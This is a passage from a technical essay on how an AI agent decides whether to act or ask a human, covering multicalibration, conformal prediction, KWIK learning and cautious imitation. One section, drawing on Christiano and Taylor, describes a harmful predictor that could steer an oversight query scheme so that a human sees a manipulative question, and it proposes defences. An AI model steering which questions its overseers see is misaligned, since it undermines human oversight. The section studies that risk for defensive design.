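A typical algorithm finds a group and a range of scores where the condition fails, shifts the predictions there by the average error, and repeats. Here it would lower the predictions for shared files from 0.97 to 0.79, then raise those for personal files to 0.99. Each correction reduces the average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

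If $\alpha$ were 0.02, the original score would pass, because the condition multiplies the error in a group by the group's share of the cases. For a group that makes up 1% of cases, the score could be wrong by any amount and the product would never exceed 0.01. Limiting the error in small groups therefore requires a very small $\alpha$, which takes a lot of data.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching a multicalibration error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ labelled cases when the collection of groups can grow as the required precision increases. Ordinary calibration takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.02 would require 125,000 cases instead of 2,500. With a fixed number of groups, multicalibration also takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$, so a designer with one user's answers should start with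 a short list of groups that seem likely to matter. Conformal prediction can work with far fewer labels, but its basic guarantee also holds only on average.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applied multicalibration to LLM judges, which tend to favour answers that are longer, in a particular position, or from their own model family. The method treats each bias as miscalibration on a group, such as comparisons in which the first answer is longer. Its inputs were the judge's score and a numerical summary of the two answers, without group labels.

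Across five data sets, the method reduced the median calibration error by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. It beat methods that adjust only the overall score in all 14 combinations of data set and bias, and raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. Adding the group labels helped further, especially for length, where the remaining error fell by about another third. The benefit depended on the amount of data. The remaining position error was 2.8% on a set of 73,900 comparisons but 13.4% on a set of 709.

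*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* also proves that some bias can remain if the method's inputs don't reveal where the errors are. If a tidying agent can't see who has access to a folder, and nothing else about the files indicates this, recalibration can't separate the shared files from the personal ones. The easiest fix may then be to let the agent read the folder's sharing settings.

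## Conformal prediction and what it guarantees

*Conformal prediction* uses labelled examples to choose a cutoff for the confidence score, without changing the score to make it more accurate, as recalibration does. The options that pass the cutoff form a *prediction set*, which contains the right option at a rate the designer chooses, say 90%, even if the score is badly calibrated. The agent can act when the set contains one option and ask when it contains several.

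### A cutoff from 19 examples

Suppose the tidying agent can delete a file, archive it or leave it alone, and the human model divides a total confidence of 1 among the three options. The designer takes 19 files the model has not trained on and asks the user which option is right for each. A file's *error score* is one minus the confidence the model gave to the right option. If the user wanted a file archived and the model gave archiving 0.75, the error score is 0.25.

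For a permitted error of $\alpha$ and $n$ examples, the cutoff is the $k$-th smallest error score, with

$$
k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil=\lceil 0.9\times 20\rceil=18.
$$

If the 18th smallest score is 0.70, every option with a confidence of at least 0.30 enters the set.

| File | Delete | Archive | Leave | Prediction set | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | delete | deletes |
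| Old draft | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | delete, archive | asks |
| Export | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 | delete | deletes |

The agent deletes the export at a confidence of only 0.44, because neither alternative reaches 0.30. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would have made it ask.

If the new file comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its error score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. It therefore has an 18/20 chance of being among the 18 lowest, in which case the set contains the right option. This proof requires only *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 20 examples is equally likely, so the confidences don't have to be probabilities. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) also states that, without ties, the set contains the right option at a rate of at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, so the method isn't needlessly cautious.

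Statisticians use "coverage" for this rate, the share of prediction sets that contain the right option. We call it *set coverage* to distinguish it from the gate's coverage, which is the share of decisions the agent takes alone.

Coverage of 90% requires at least nine labels, and the 99.9% that suited the family photographs requires at least 999. With fewer labels, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the set has to include every option.

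The true set coverage also depends on which examples the designer happens to draw, and a designer usually calibrates only once. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out what can be guaranteed for a single calibration set. With 19 examples and a target of 90%, there is an 8% chance that the true set coverage is below 80%, and a 1% chance that it is below 70%.

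### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In one of their examples, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four different next steps. The program adds "an option not listed here" and shuffles the five.
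2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probabilities it gives to the letters A to E are the confidences.
3. The options that pass the cutoff form the prediction set.
4. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option from the set, or halts the robot if the right option isn't there.

The multiple-choice format matters because a language model gives long sentences lower probabilities than short ones, regardless of their meaning. In a simulation with vague quantities such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help 79% of the time when it used multiple choice and every time when it used the probability of the whole sentence as the score.

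Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios for each type of task, and labeling each set took between an hour and a half and four hours. They wanted to be 99% sure that the guarantee held for the particular 400 they had drawn. For a target of 85%, that means calibrating with a permitted error of about 11% instead of 15%.

Tasks with several steps need a further idea. If each of 20 independent steps had a set coverage of 90%, all 20 sets would contain the right option only 12% of the time. The steps aren't even independent, since what the robot does at one step changes what it sees at the next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example and score it by its weakest step:

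$$
\hat f(\text{task})=\min_t \hat f(x_t)_{y_t},
$$

where $\hat f(x_t)_{y_t}$ is the confidence in the right option $y_t$ at step $t$. If the confidences at three steps are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the task's score is 0.4.

In use, the robot can apply the same cutoff at each step without seeing later steps, because the lowest confidence in the task passes the cutoff exactly when every confidence does. As long as the set contains the right option, the robot either takes it or has the person choose it, so it stays on the path that the calibration examples followed. Calibration limits how often a task includes a set that misses the right option. The lowest of many confidences tends to be low, so longer tasks need a looser cutoff, which produces larger sets and more questions.

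### How often the robot succeeded and how often it asked

In the experiment closest to a tidying agent's task, a robot arm had to sort three toy foods by a person's preferences, putting foods the person liked on a blue plate and foods they disliked on a green one. The prompt gave the language model only some of the preferences, such as that the person liked corn and pears and disliked pretzels and mustard, and the model had to infer the rest. The second row of the table is for a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

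| Task | Target | Right plan with KnowNo | Right plan without help | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food by preference | 75% | 76% | 41% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Kitchen tasks | 85% | 87% | 62% | 67% of trials |

KnowNo came close to its target both times. A simpler method, which adds options until their confidences reach a chosen total, needed help on 72% of the sorting steps and 81% of the kitchen trials to get the same share of plans right. The guarantee covers only the plan, not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes chose the right step and then failed to carry it out.

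These results date from 2023 and used PaLM 2, a now far outdated language model, so the amount of help the robot needed is a poor guide to what an agent would need today. The comparison between models is still useful because it shows that conformal prediction makes up for a weaker model by having the robot ask more often. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the kitchen plans were still right 87% of the time, but the robot had to ask in 86% of cases.

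The person in the sorting task was also simulated, with a fixed preference for healthy food. Real users are less consistent. A robot that asks in 92% of trials and still gets a quarter of them wrong would not save a user much work.

The target also combines decisions the robot made with decisions the person made. In the kitchen, the robot acted without help in 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans came from trials where it didn't ask, 39% of its unassisted plans would have been wrong, and the guarantee would still have held. Set coverage is the wrong measure for a user who wants to know how often the agent deletes the wrong file on its own. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) has a more suitable target. Its system either gives one answer or abstains, and the method limits the error rate among the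 answers it gives.

### Successors

Since the guarantee holds for any score, researchers have since mostly tried to improve the score so that the robot asks for help less often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planning model to produce smaller prediction sets, and reports substantially fewer requests for help at the same set coverage.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A second model judges which descriptions fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If the prediction set holds one movement, the robot carries it out. If it holds several options, the robot asks what the user meant. If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take the controls and learns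 from the correction.

The sets also have to contain every acceptable option, whereas KnowNo's need to contain only one. This suits ambiguous requests. If the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and the robot doesn't know which hand that is, a set with only one of the two holes would let the robot guess instead of asking.

The choice of score made a large difference. When the judging model reasoned step by step before giving its confidences, the robot often asked for clarification nearly every time. The robot did best when the model first listed what the user might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, and then judged the options under each one. With this score, the sets reached the 85% target in a simulation and two physical tasks. People had to intervene in 5% to 6% of steps, compared with 16% to 27% for EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help when trained copies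 of a model disagree. But each task had only 40 test cases, so a measured set coverage of 85% could easily be off by five or six points.

### What has to be true

The calibration examples must come from the same distribution as the cases the agent will meet. Answers to ordinary queries don't, because the agent asks only about doubtful files, so the designer needs a random sample of all proposals.

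The calibration data can also stop matching the situations an agent meets later. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set alarm thresholds for a two-armed robot, and warns that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold once the surroundings, the operators or the hardware change. An agent's own learning also causes such a change. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) bases its threshold for asking on the states that a new robot visits, but a trained robot visits different ones. The paper keeps the threshold as a practical rule without the formal guarantee.

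Long tasks make the assumption harder to satisfy. KnowNo's method needs complete examples of the task, from the same distribution as later tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that confidence that looked sound across all the steps pooled together could still be too high late in the task. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

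The overseer must also answer correctly, both during calibration and afterwards, an assumption that Ren and colleagues list among their limitations.

### Average coverage and coverage at a point

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average. Suppose the sets contain the right option for 99% of files in personal folders, which make up 90% of the total, and for 9% of files in shared folders. The set coverage is

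$$
0.9\times0.99+0.1\times0.09=0.90,
$$

exactly as promised, although the sets for shared files are nearly always wrong. *Marginal coverage* is this average over all cases, and *conditional coverage* is the rate for cases with particular features. In practice, hard cases tend to lose out. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that language models' sets can cover easy prompts more often than promised and hard ones less often.

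Vovk, building on a similar result by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every single file without further assumptions. If a method guarantees coverage of $1-\epsilon$ at every point, whatever the data are like, then at almost any point that has no chance of recurring exactly, it must include *each* possible answer with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 10%, an agent choosing between deleting and leaving a file would have to include each option at least 90% of the time. It would therefore include both, and have to ask, at least 80% of the time, even for obvious thumbnails.

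The reason is that no two files are exactly alike, since they differ at least in size and date. However many answers the agent has collected, none is about this exact file, so the data can't rule out that the user feels differently about it than about even very similar files. A method guaranteed to be right in that case too has to keep both options in the set. The theorem doesn't apply to situations that repeat exactly, because the agent can collect answers about those. A method may still do well on particular files, but nobody can guarantee that it will without an assumption, such as that users treat similar files similarly.

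In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a weaker guarantee is achievable, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. One way to achieve this is to aim for 99% coverage overall. The sets then miss at most 1% of all cases, so even if every miss fell in the same tenth, they would still cover 90% of it. But 99% sets are much larger than 90% sets, so the agent asks far more often. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better, because the guarantee must hold for every possible group, including groups nobody would think of.

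Average coverage still limits how many cases can have low coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, shows that if average coverage is $1-\alpha$, then for any $\delta$, at least a share $1-\delta$ of cases have coverage of at least $1-\alpha/\delta$. With an average of 90%, no more than a fifth of cases can have coverage below 50%, and no more than 11% can have coverage as low as 9%. The shared-folder example is therefore close to the worst possible. A designer who can estimate how much coverage varies gets a tighter limit. With a variance of 0.01, a typical value in Colombo's tests, at most 6% of cases can have coverage below 50%, though neither limit identifies which cases these are.

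### Guarantees for chosen groups

The problem is much easier if the designer names the groups in advance. Vovk's method computes a separate cutoff for each group from that group's own examples, so the guarantee holds within each group.

This is enough to fix the error in the earlier example, where the human model gave every deletion a 0.97 probability of approval, although the user would approve 99% in personal folders and 79% in shared ones. With a permitted error of 5% and one cutoff for all files, every set would contain only "delete". The sets would be right 97% of the time, and the agent would never ask. With separate cutoffs, "delete" alone would be wrong for 21% of shared files, which is more than the permitted 5%. The cutoff for shared folders therefore rises until every set there also includes "leave", and the agent asks about every shared file.

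Nineteen labels from shared folders would almost certainly be enough. At this sample size the cutoff is the largest error score, so a single refusal raises it, and the chance of at least one refusal is 99%. But 19 labels are too few for personal folders, because there is a 17% chance that they include one of the rare refusals, which would make the agent ask about every personal file too.

The groups can also depend on the right answer, which Vovk recommends when one kind of mistake is worse than another, as when a spam filter discards real mail. For the tidying agent, the designer would calibrate on files that the user wants to keep. If "leave" is in the set for 99% of those files, the agent will delete at most 1% of them without asking. This guarantee is much closer to what a user wants to know than 90% coverage overall, and it requires at least 99 examples of files the user wants to keep.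 It is still an average within its group, so the 1% could consist entirely of family photographs. The number of questions again depends on the score. If the model gives every file a score of 0.97, the agent can meet the guarantee only by asking about every file.

Groups may overlap, and the same idea extends to them. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs* follows an approach by Gibbs and colleagues, which requires

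$$
\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\,(\mathbf 1\{\text{right option in set}\}-(1-\alpha))\bigr]=0
$$

for every function $f$ in a chosen collection. If the only function is $f=1$, this is the ordinary average. If $f$ is 1 for shared files and 0 for others, it is the guarantee for shared folders. A collection of all possible functions would demand the right coverage at every point, which is impossible, so the designer has to choose a limited one, as with multicalibration.

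### Weighting for a known shift

Suppose a tenth of the calibration files were in shared folders, but the user has since joined a project and half of the new proposals involve shared files. The designer can correct for this by weighting each calibration file by its kind's current share divided by its share in the calibration set. Shared files get a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$ and personal files $0.5/0.9\approx 0.56$. The cutoff is then the error score below which 90% of the total weight lies. The total includes the new file's weight, which is counted as if its score were the highest.

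This weighting restores average coverage for the new mix of files, but it doesn't equalise coverage between the two kinds. It also works only if the designer knows the new proportions and the user still feels the same about each kind of file. With these weights, 100 labels are about as informative as 36 unweighted ones, because ten shared files carry half the weight.

A related method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current case, which is meant to make coverage more even. Colombo tested it on four data sets with a target of 95%. Coverage varied about as much as with the basic method, and average coverage fell to between 93.0% and 94.1%.

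### Updating the cutoff from the overseer's answers

When the change isn't known in advance, the agent can adjust its cutoff as answers come in. Let $q_t$ be the cutoff on the error score at decision $t$, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set missed the right option and 0 if it didn't. The basic online rule is

$$
q_{t+1}=q_t+\gamma\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha),
$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\gamma=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a miss raises the cutoff by 0.045, which lets more options in, and a hit lowers it by 0.005. The cutoff settles where there is one miss for every nine hits. This works for any sequence of cases, even if the user's preferences keep changing, because the rule corrects whatever error rate it observes.

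However, the rule needs the right answer after every decision, and an agent that asked that often would be useless. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, extended the rule to agents that get only occasional answers. The agent updates only when it gets an answer, and divides the step by $p_t$, the probability of getting one, to make up for the answers it didn't get. They prove that the long-run error rate still approaches $\alpha$. If the agent gets answers to a tenth of its decisions and uses the step size above, their bound allows the error rate to differ from $\alpha$ by up to three percentage points after 1,000 decisions.

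Dividing by $p_t$ can make the cutoff change sharply. At $p_t=0.1$, one observed miss raises the cutoff by 0.45, enough to put most options in the set for a while. When Zhao and colleagues tried the method on share prices with a tenth of the answers observed, large steps gave much wider prediction intervals. The method also fails if $p_t$ is zero for some cases. With an ordinary gate, $p_t$ is zero whenever the agent is confident, because the agent doesn't ask. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the human sometimes steps in without being asked, but a tidying agent would need random checks to keep $p_t$ above zero.

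The online method's advantage over a fixed test of uncertainty appears when the user changes their mind. Zhao and colleagues had a robot arm learn to wipe a line off a surface with a straight stroke, after which the expert switched to a zigzag. EnsembleDAgger asked relatively little because it relies on disagreement among copies of the robot's policy, and copies trained on the old demonstrations tended to agree. The online method widened its predicted range when the expert's actions fell outside it, so the robot asked more often and learned the new stroke sooner.

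The long-run guarantee only covers an average over time, so an agent could satisfy it without learning anything about the user, by including every option nine times and none the tenth. The guarantee also relies on correct answers, although *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) discards some that can't be true, such as a reported miss when the set contained every option.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, studied a learner that either acts or asks and finds out the right answer only when it asks, which is the situation closest to a gate. Their method asks at random in a share $T^{-1/3}$ of $T$ decisions. Each answer shows how every candidate cutoff would have done on that case, and the method increasingly favours those that have done well. The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases fixed in advance. They also prove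 that, in the worst case, no way of choosing when to ask improves on asking at random.

A guarantee this general becomes useful only after far more decisions than one person's files will provide. If $M$ is the number of candidate cutoffs and $T$ is the number of decisions, their result implies that the expected set coverage falls short of the target by at most $(1+2\sqrt{\ln M})/T^{1/3}$, counting each query as a miss. With 11 cutoffs and 1,000 decisions, the method asks the user about roughly 100 of them and the maximum shortfall is 41 points, so with a 90% target it guarantees only 49% coverage. With a million decisions, it asks about roughly 10,000 and the maximum shortfall is 4 points. Actual coverage can be well above the guarantee.

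## Asking when plausible models of the human disagree

Conformal prediction limits the agent's error rate only on average, so the agent can still be wrong nearly every time in a particular folder. To get a guarantee that covers every decision, the agent can keep every model of the user that fits the answers so far, instead of relying on a single confidence score. It acts when all the models predict the same answer and asks when any two differ. This guarantee holds only if one of those models is right.

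Suppose every file the user has agreed to delete was both old and machine-generated, and every file the user has refused to delete was neither. Four simple rules fit this record, but they disagree about other files.

| The user approves deleting files that are | Old letter, written by hand | New export, generated |
|---|---|---|
| old | yes | no |
| generated | no | yes |
| both | no | no |
| either | yes | yes |

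The agent asks about the letter because two rules predict approval and two predict refusal. The user refuses, which rules out "old" and "either". The other two rules make different predictions about the export, so the agent asks again. The user approves, which leaves only "generated", so the agent has no more questions.

A confidence score instead averages the models' predictions. If 97 of 100 equally plausible models predict approval and three predict disapproval, the score is 0.97, and an agent with a threshold of 0.95 deletes the file. Under the new rule the agent asks, because one of those three models may be right. Trained ensembles are a rough version of this idea, but their models can all learn the same mistake. Under the new approach, the designer tries to list every rule the user might be following.

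### A game the agent loses by being wrong once

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this idea into a formal game, usually called KWIK after the paper's title:

1. The learner knows a set $H$ of candidate functions, a permitted error $\varepsilon$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$. The environment picks one candidate as the right one and doesn't reveal it.
2. In each round the environment presents an input. The inputs can come in any order, including the worst one for the learner.
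3. The learner either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know".
4. If a prediction is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the learner loses the whole game.
5. If the learner answers "I don't know", it sees the right answer, possibly with noise.

A KWIK algorithm has to keep its probability of ever giving an inaccurate answer below $\delta$ while limiting how often it answers "I don't know". This framework suits an agent that must decide whether to act or ask, because the learner finds out the right answer only when it asks. Unlike conformal prediction, it doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones. Li and colleagues designed it for agents whose actions affect which cases they see next.

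In their opening example, an agent looks for the lowest-cost of three routes and starts with the middle one, which costs 13. A standard regression on that trip's costs predicts 14 for the top route, so the agent never tries it, although its true cost is 12. Many other predictions also fit the data. If the agent checked which costs the data determine, it would find that the cost of one stretch of the top route was still unknown.

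The simplest bound on the number of queries has a short proof. Suppose that each of $n$ candidate models gives a definite yes or no for every file, that one of them is always right, and that the user answers without error.

- When the agent acts, all the remaining candidates agree. The right one is still among them, because no correct answer can remove it, so the action is right.
- When the agent asks, at least two remaining candidates disagree. The user's answer contradicts at least one of them, and the agent removes it.
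- Only $n-1$ candidates are wrong, so the agent asks at most $n-1$ times.

For the four rules about old and generated files, the limit is three queries. The agent needed only two because the first answer removed two rules.

An agent can ask far fewer questions when it has a short list of candidate models. Li and colleagues describe a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. Ten patrons can form 1,024 different groups, and an agent that only memorised outcomes might have to ask about all of them. But there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so an agent that compares these candidate pairs asks at most 89 times.

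Some simple rules still take many questions to learn. Suppose the user minds losing exactly one of 1,024 files, and the agent doesn't know which. Until it finds that file, for every file it hasn't asked about, at least one candidate model predicts that the user wants to keep it, so in the worst case the agent asks 1,023 times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, use an example of this kind to argue for allowing a few mistakes. An agent allowed one mistake needs no questions here, since it can delete files until the user objects, but by then it has deleted the only file the user minded losing.

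In other cases the trade is better. Sayedi and colleagues prove that allowing one mistake cuts the worst case from $n-1$ queries to about $\sqrt{2n}$. With 1,000 candidates, that is 45 instead of 999. The agent follows the majority when only a few candidates disagree and asks when many do. Each query then removes many candidates, and a mistake leaves only a few. If a query counts as 1 and an unwanted deletion as 20, the worst-case total is 65, compared with 999 without mistakes. If the deletion counts as 1,000, the total is 1,045, and never being wrong is slightly better. The result also assumes that the agent finds out about its mistake, but a user may not notice a missing file for months.

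Noisy answers cost more again, because a single answer can no longer rule out a candidate. If the user approves some share of a certain kind of file, apparently at random, Li and colleagues' bound for learning that share to within $\varepsilon$ is

$$
\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}
$$

queries. Getting within five percentage points with 95% certainty takes 738. For a rule that adds up $d$ weighted features, noise raises the bound from $d$ queries to roughly $d^3/\varepsilon^4$. *Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki article on predicting people's answers, notes that KWIK guarantees were hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of candidates or a linear rule.

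### Predictors that disagree on purpose

A candidate model could also be worse than mistaken. Paul Christiano, who proposed the random checks described earlier, considered a system that answers many questions a day by predicting what a human would say, when the human has time to check only a few. He asked whether the system could use its predictions to choose which ones to check.

Suppose the system gives 50% probability each to the right model of the human and to a rival that matches it except in a few situations chosen to do harm. Christiano's example, which he called exotic, is the hypothesis that the system's observations come from a simulation that someone controls. Checks on typical questions would almost never expose the rival, but a single check in one of the chosen situations would. The system therefore has to find such a situation before making many decisions that depend on it.

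One approach is to search for questions on which the predictors disagree and ask the human those. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Taylor's reply to Christiano, points out that this gives a harmful predictor some control over what the human reads. If that predictor disagrees with the others only on a question that would mislead or manipulate the human, the search will find that question and show it to them.

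Taylor proposes asking the human only questions that come up in the normal course of work. For each one, the system compares the predictors that have scored well so far. If they roughly agree, it uses their answer. If they differ significantly, it asks the human, uses the human's answer and updates every predictor's score. A harmful predictor can still trigger a query when a particular question comes up, but a question that comes up naturally is unlikely to harm the person who reads it. Under the assumptions of the $n-1$ bound, each query also removes at least one predictor, which limits how much of the human's time the predictors can waste.

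Keeping to natural questions also helps when no part of the system is adversarial, because active learners often produce strange questions when they search for the most informative one, as jessicat notes.

The disadvantage is that the predictors may disagree when nobody is free to answer. Taylor's partial solution is to guess which questions will come up and ask early about any on which the predictors disagree. The search for these questions must not inspect the predictors' internals or go through a huge number of possibilities, because a search that powerful would start finding the harmful questions again. The delay hardly matters for a tidying agent, because a file can usually wait until morning, but a self-driving car often has to act before anyone can answer.

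### Imitating someone who isn't consistent

People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, so an agent that removed a model after one wrong prediction would soon remove the right one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replaced removal with weights. Their imitator learns from a demonstrator, here the user, while it works. It starts with a list of possible policies. Each policy gives a probability for every action the user might take in every situation, and each has a prior weight. The imitator then repeats these steps:

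1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the choices the user made. Its own actions don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the policies by weight and takes the $n$-th one seriously if
$$
w(\pi_n)\ge\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\pi_m),
$$
where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designer chooses.
3. It takes each action with the *lowest* probability that any policy in this set gives to it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, which we call $\theta$, the imitator asks the user to choose the action.

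Suppose the imitator has three policies for an old draft.

| Policy | Weight | Delete | Archive | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

With $\alpha=0.1$, policy C would need a weight of 0.10 to count, so only A and B do. The lowest probabilities they assign to the actions are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.02, and the imitator asks the remaining 13% of the time. A smaller $\alpha$ makes it more cautious. With $\alpha=0.01$, policy C counts too, the lowest probability for deletion falls to 0.10, and the imitator asks 83% of the time.

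If the user's true policy is in the set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the user would be. So if the user would never delete a signed lease, the lowest probability any policy in the set gives to deleting it is zero, and the imitator won't delete it without asking.

Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agency with three clients, each of whom leaves once the bookings clearly don't match their tastes. For each restaurant booking, the demonstrator makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She makes each choice at random, and the probability of a "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the choice, so there are 531,441 possible policies. Over 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,300 required a booking, the imitator asked 487 times on average, or for about 4% of bookings. No client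 left in any of the 20 runs.

The first theorem limits how much the imitator asks. If $w$ is the prior weight of the true policy and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$
\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\theta_t^3\right]\le\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).
$$

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must fall towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking completely. A second theorem shows that the true policy always stays in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. If $w$ is 0.001, an $\alpha$ of 0.00001 makes this lower bound 99%.

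The bound on queries is far too loose to predict anything. For the travel agency, if all policies start with equal weight, the right-hand side is about $2\times10^{50}$, while the left-hand side can't exceed the number of time steps. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, the bound also grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$, so doubling a list of equally weighted policies multiplies the bound by at least 16. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and suggest having the user make every decision at first, which usually raises the weight of the true policy quickly. The 487 queries are better evidence that the method is practical, but they come from an example whose list was certain to contain the true policy.

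The main result covers disasters that would be very unlikely if the user made every decision, such as losing a year of photographs. For any one decision, the imitator and the user together are at most $1+\theta$ times as likely to take a given action as the user alone. These factors can multiply over many decisions. If a disaster has a tiny probability $p$ under the user, the bound on its probability under the imitator is roughly

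$$
\frac{t^2 s}{(\ln(1/p))^3},
$$

where $t$ is the number of decisions and $s$ is the right-hand side of the bound on queries. The bound goes to zero as $p$ does, but extremely slowly, since making a disaster a thousand times rarer adds only about 7 to the logarithm. It is therefore of practical use mainly for things the user would never do at all.

The imitator also doesn't ask about ambiguous cases. If every policy in the set assigns a probability of 0.5 to the user deleting any given screenshot, the lowest probabilities for deleting and keeping add up to 1, and the imitator deletes a random half of the screenshots without asking. To avoid this, a designer can have each model predict the probability of approval and let the agent act only if the lowest prediction passes the threshold. The agent would then ask about a screenshot because every model predicts about a 0.5 probability of approval,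 and about an unfamiliar disk image because at least one model predicts refusal.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

When a mistake seems too bad for any finite loss to represent, the cost rule sets the threshold to 1 and the agent always asks. The agent could ask less often if plausible models agree, because their agreement may rule out the mistake altogether.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies this to an agent that pursues rewards instead of imitating someone. The agent has a list of *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. It takes the most probable models, enough to cover a share $\beta$ of its total belief (say 99%), and picks the plan with the highest worst-case value across them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has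 a worst-case value of zero.

The safety proof relies on a hypothetical model. Suppose nobody has ever deleted a file from the shared folder. The list of models includes a copy of the true world-model, changed only so that the first such deletion reduces all later rewards to zero. Until somebody deletes a shared file, the copy makes the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can lower its weight relative to the true model's. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the copy stays in the set and the deletion has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. If the copy has a prior weight of $v$, the probability that the agent ever makes the first such deletion by itself is at most $(1-\beta)/v$, which is 1% when $v=0.001$ and $\beta=0.99999$.

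This works for any event that is simple enough to compute, even if nobody has thought of it, and the agent still asks less and less over time. But it protects only against events that have never happened before, so once the user has deleted one shared file, the theorem doesn't cover the next deletion. The method also makes the agent wary of harmless new events, such as deleting a file in a new format. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is computationally feasible only with very simple sets of models.

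Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, asked how much help an agent needs if it has to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. At step $t$ the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either picks an action $a_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let $\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$ be the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe. The probability of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

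$$
\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t).
$$

The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only by asking. To make learning feasible, Plaut and colleagues assume that knowledge carries over between similar situations. If $x$ and $x'$ are a distance $D$ apart, using the mentor's action for $x'$ in situation $x$ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most $KD$, for some constant $K$.

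Their first result is that even with this assumption, if the agent's share of queries falls to zero as the run gets longer, its worst-case probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, although the mentor would never cause one.

The proof represents possible situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries a small one, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Take 10,000 sections, a million decisions, 1,000 queries and $K=1$. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, so the agent has to guess in those and chooses wrongly in about 450,000 decisions. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 risk of causing catastrophe, which leaves the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. With far more sections, each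 mistake would carry too little risk to matter, and with fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask about every section.

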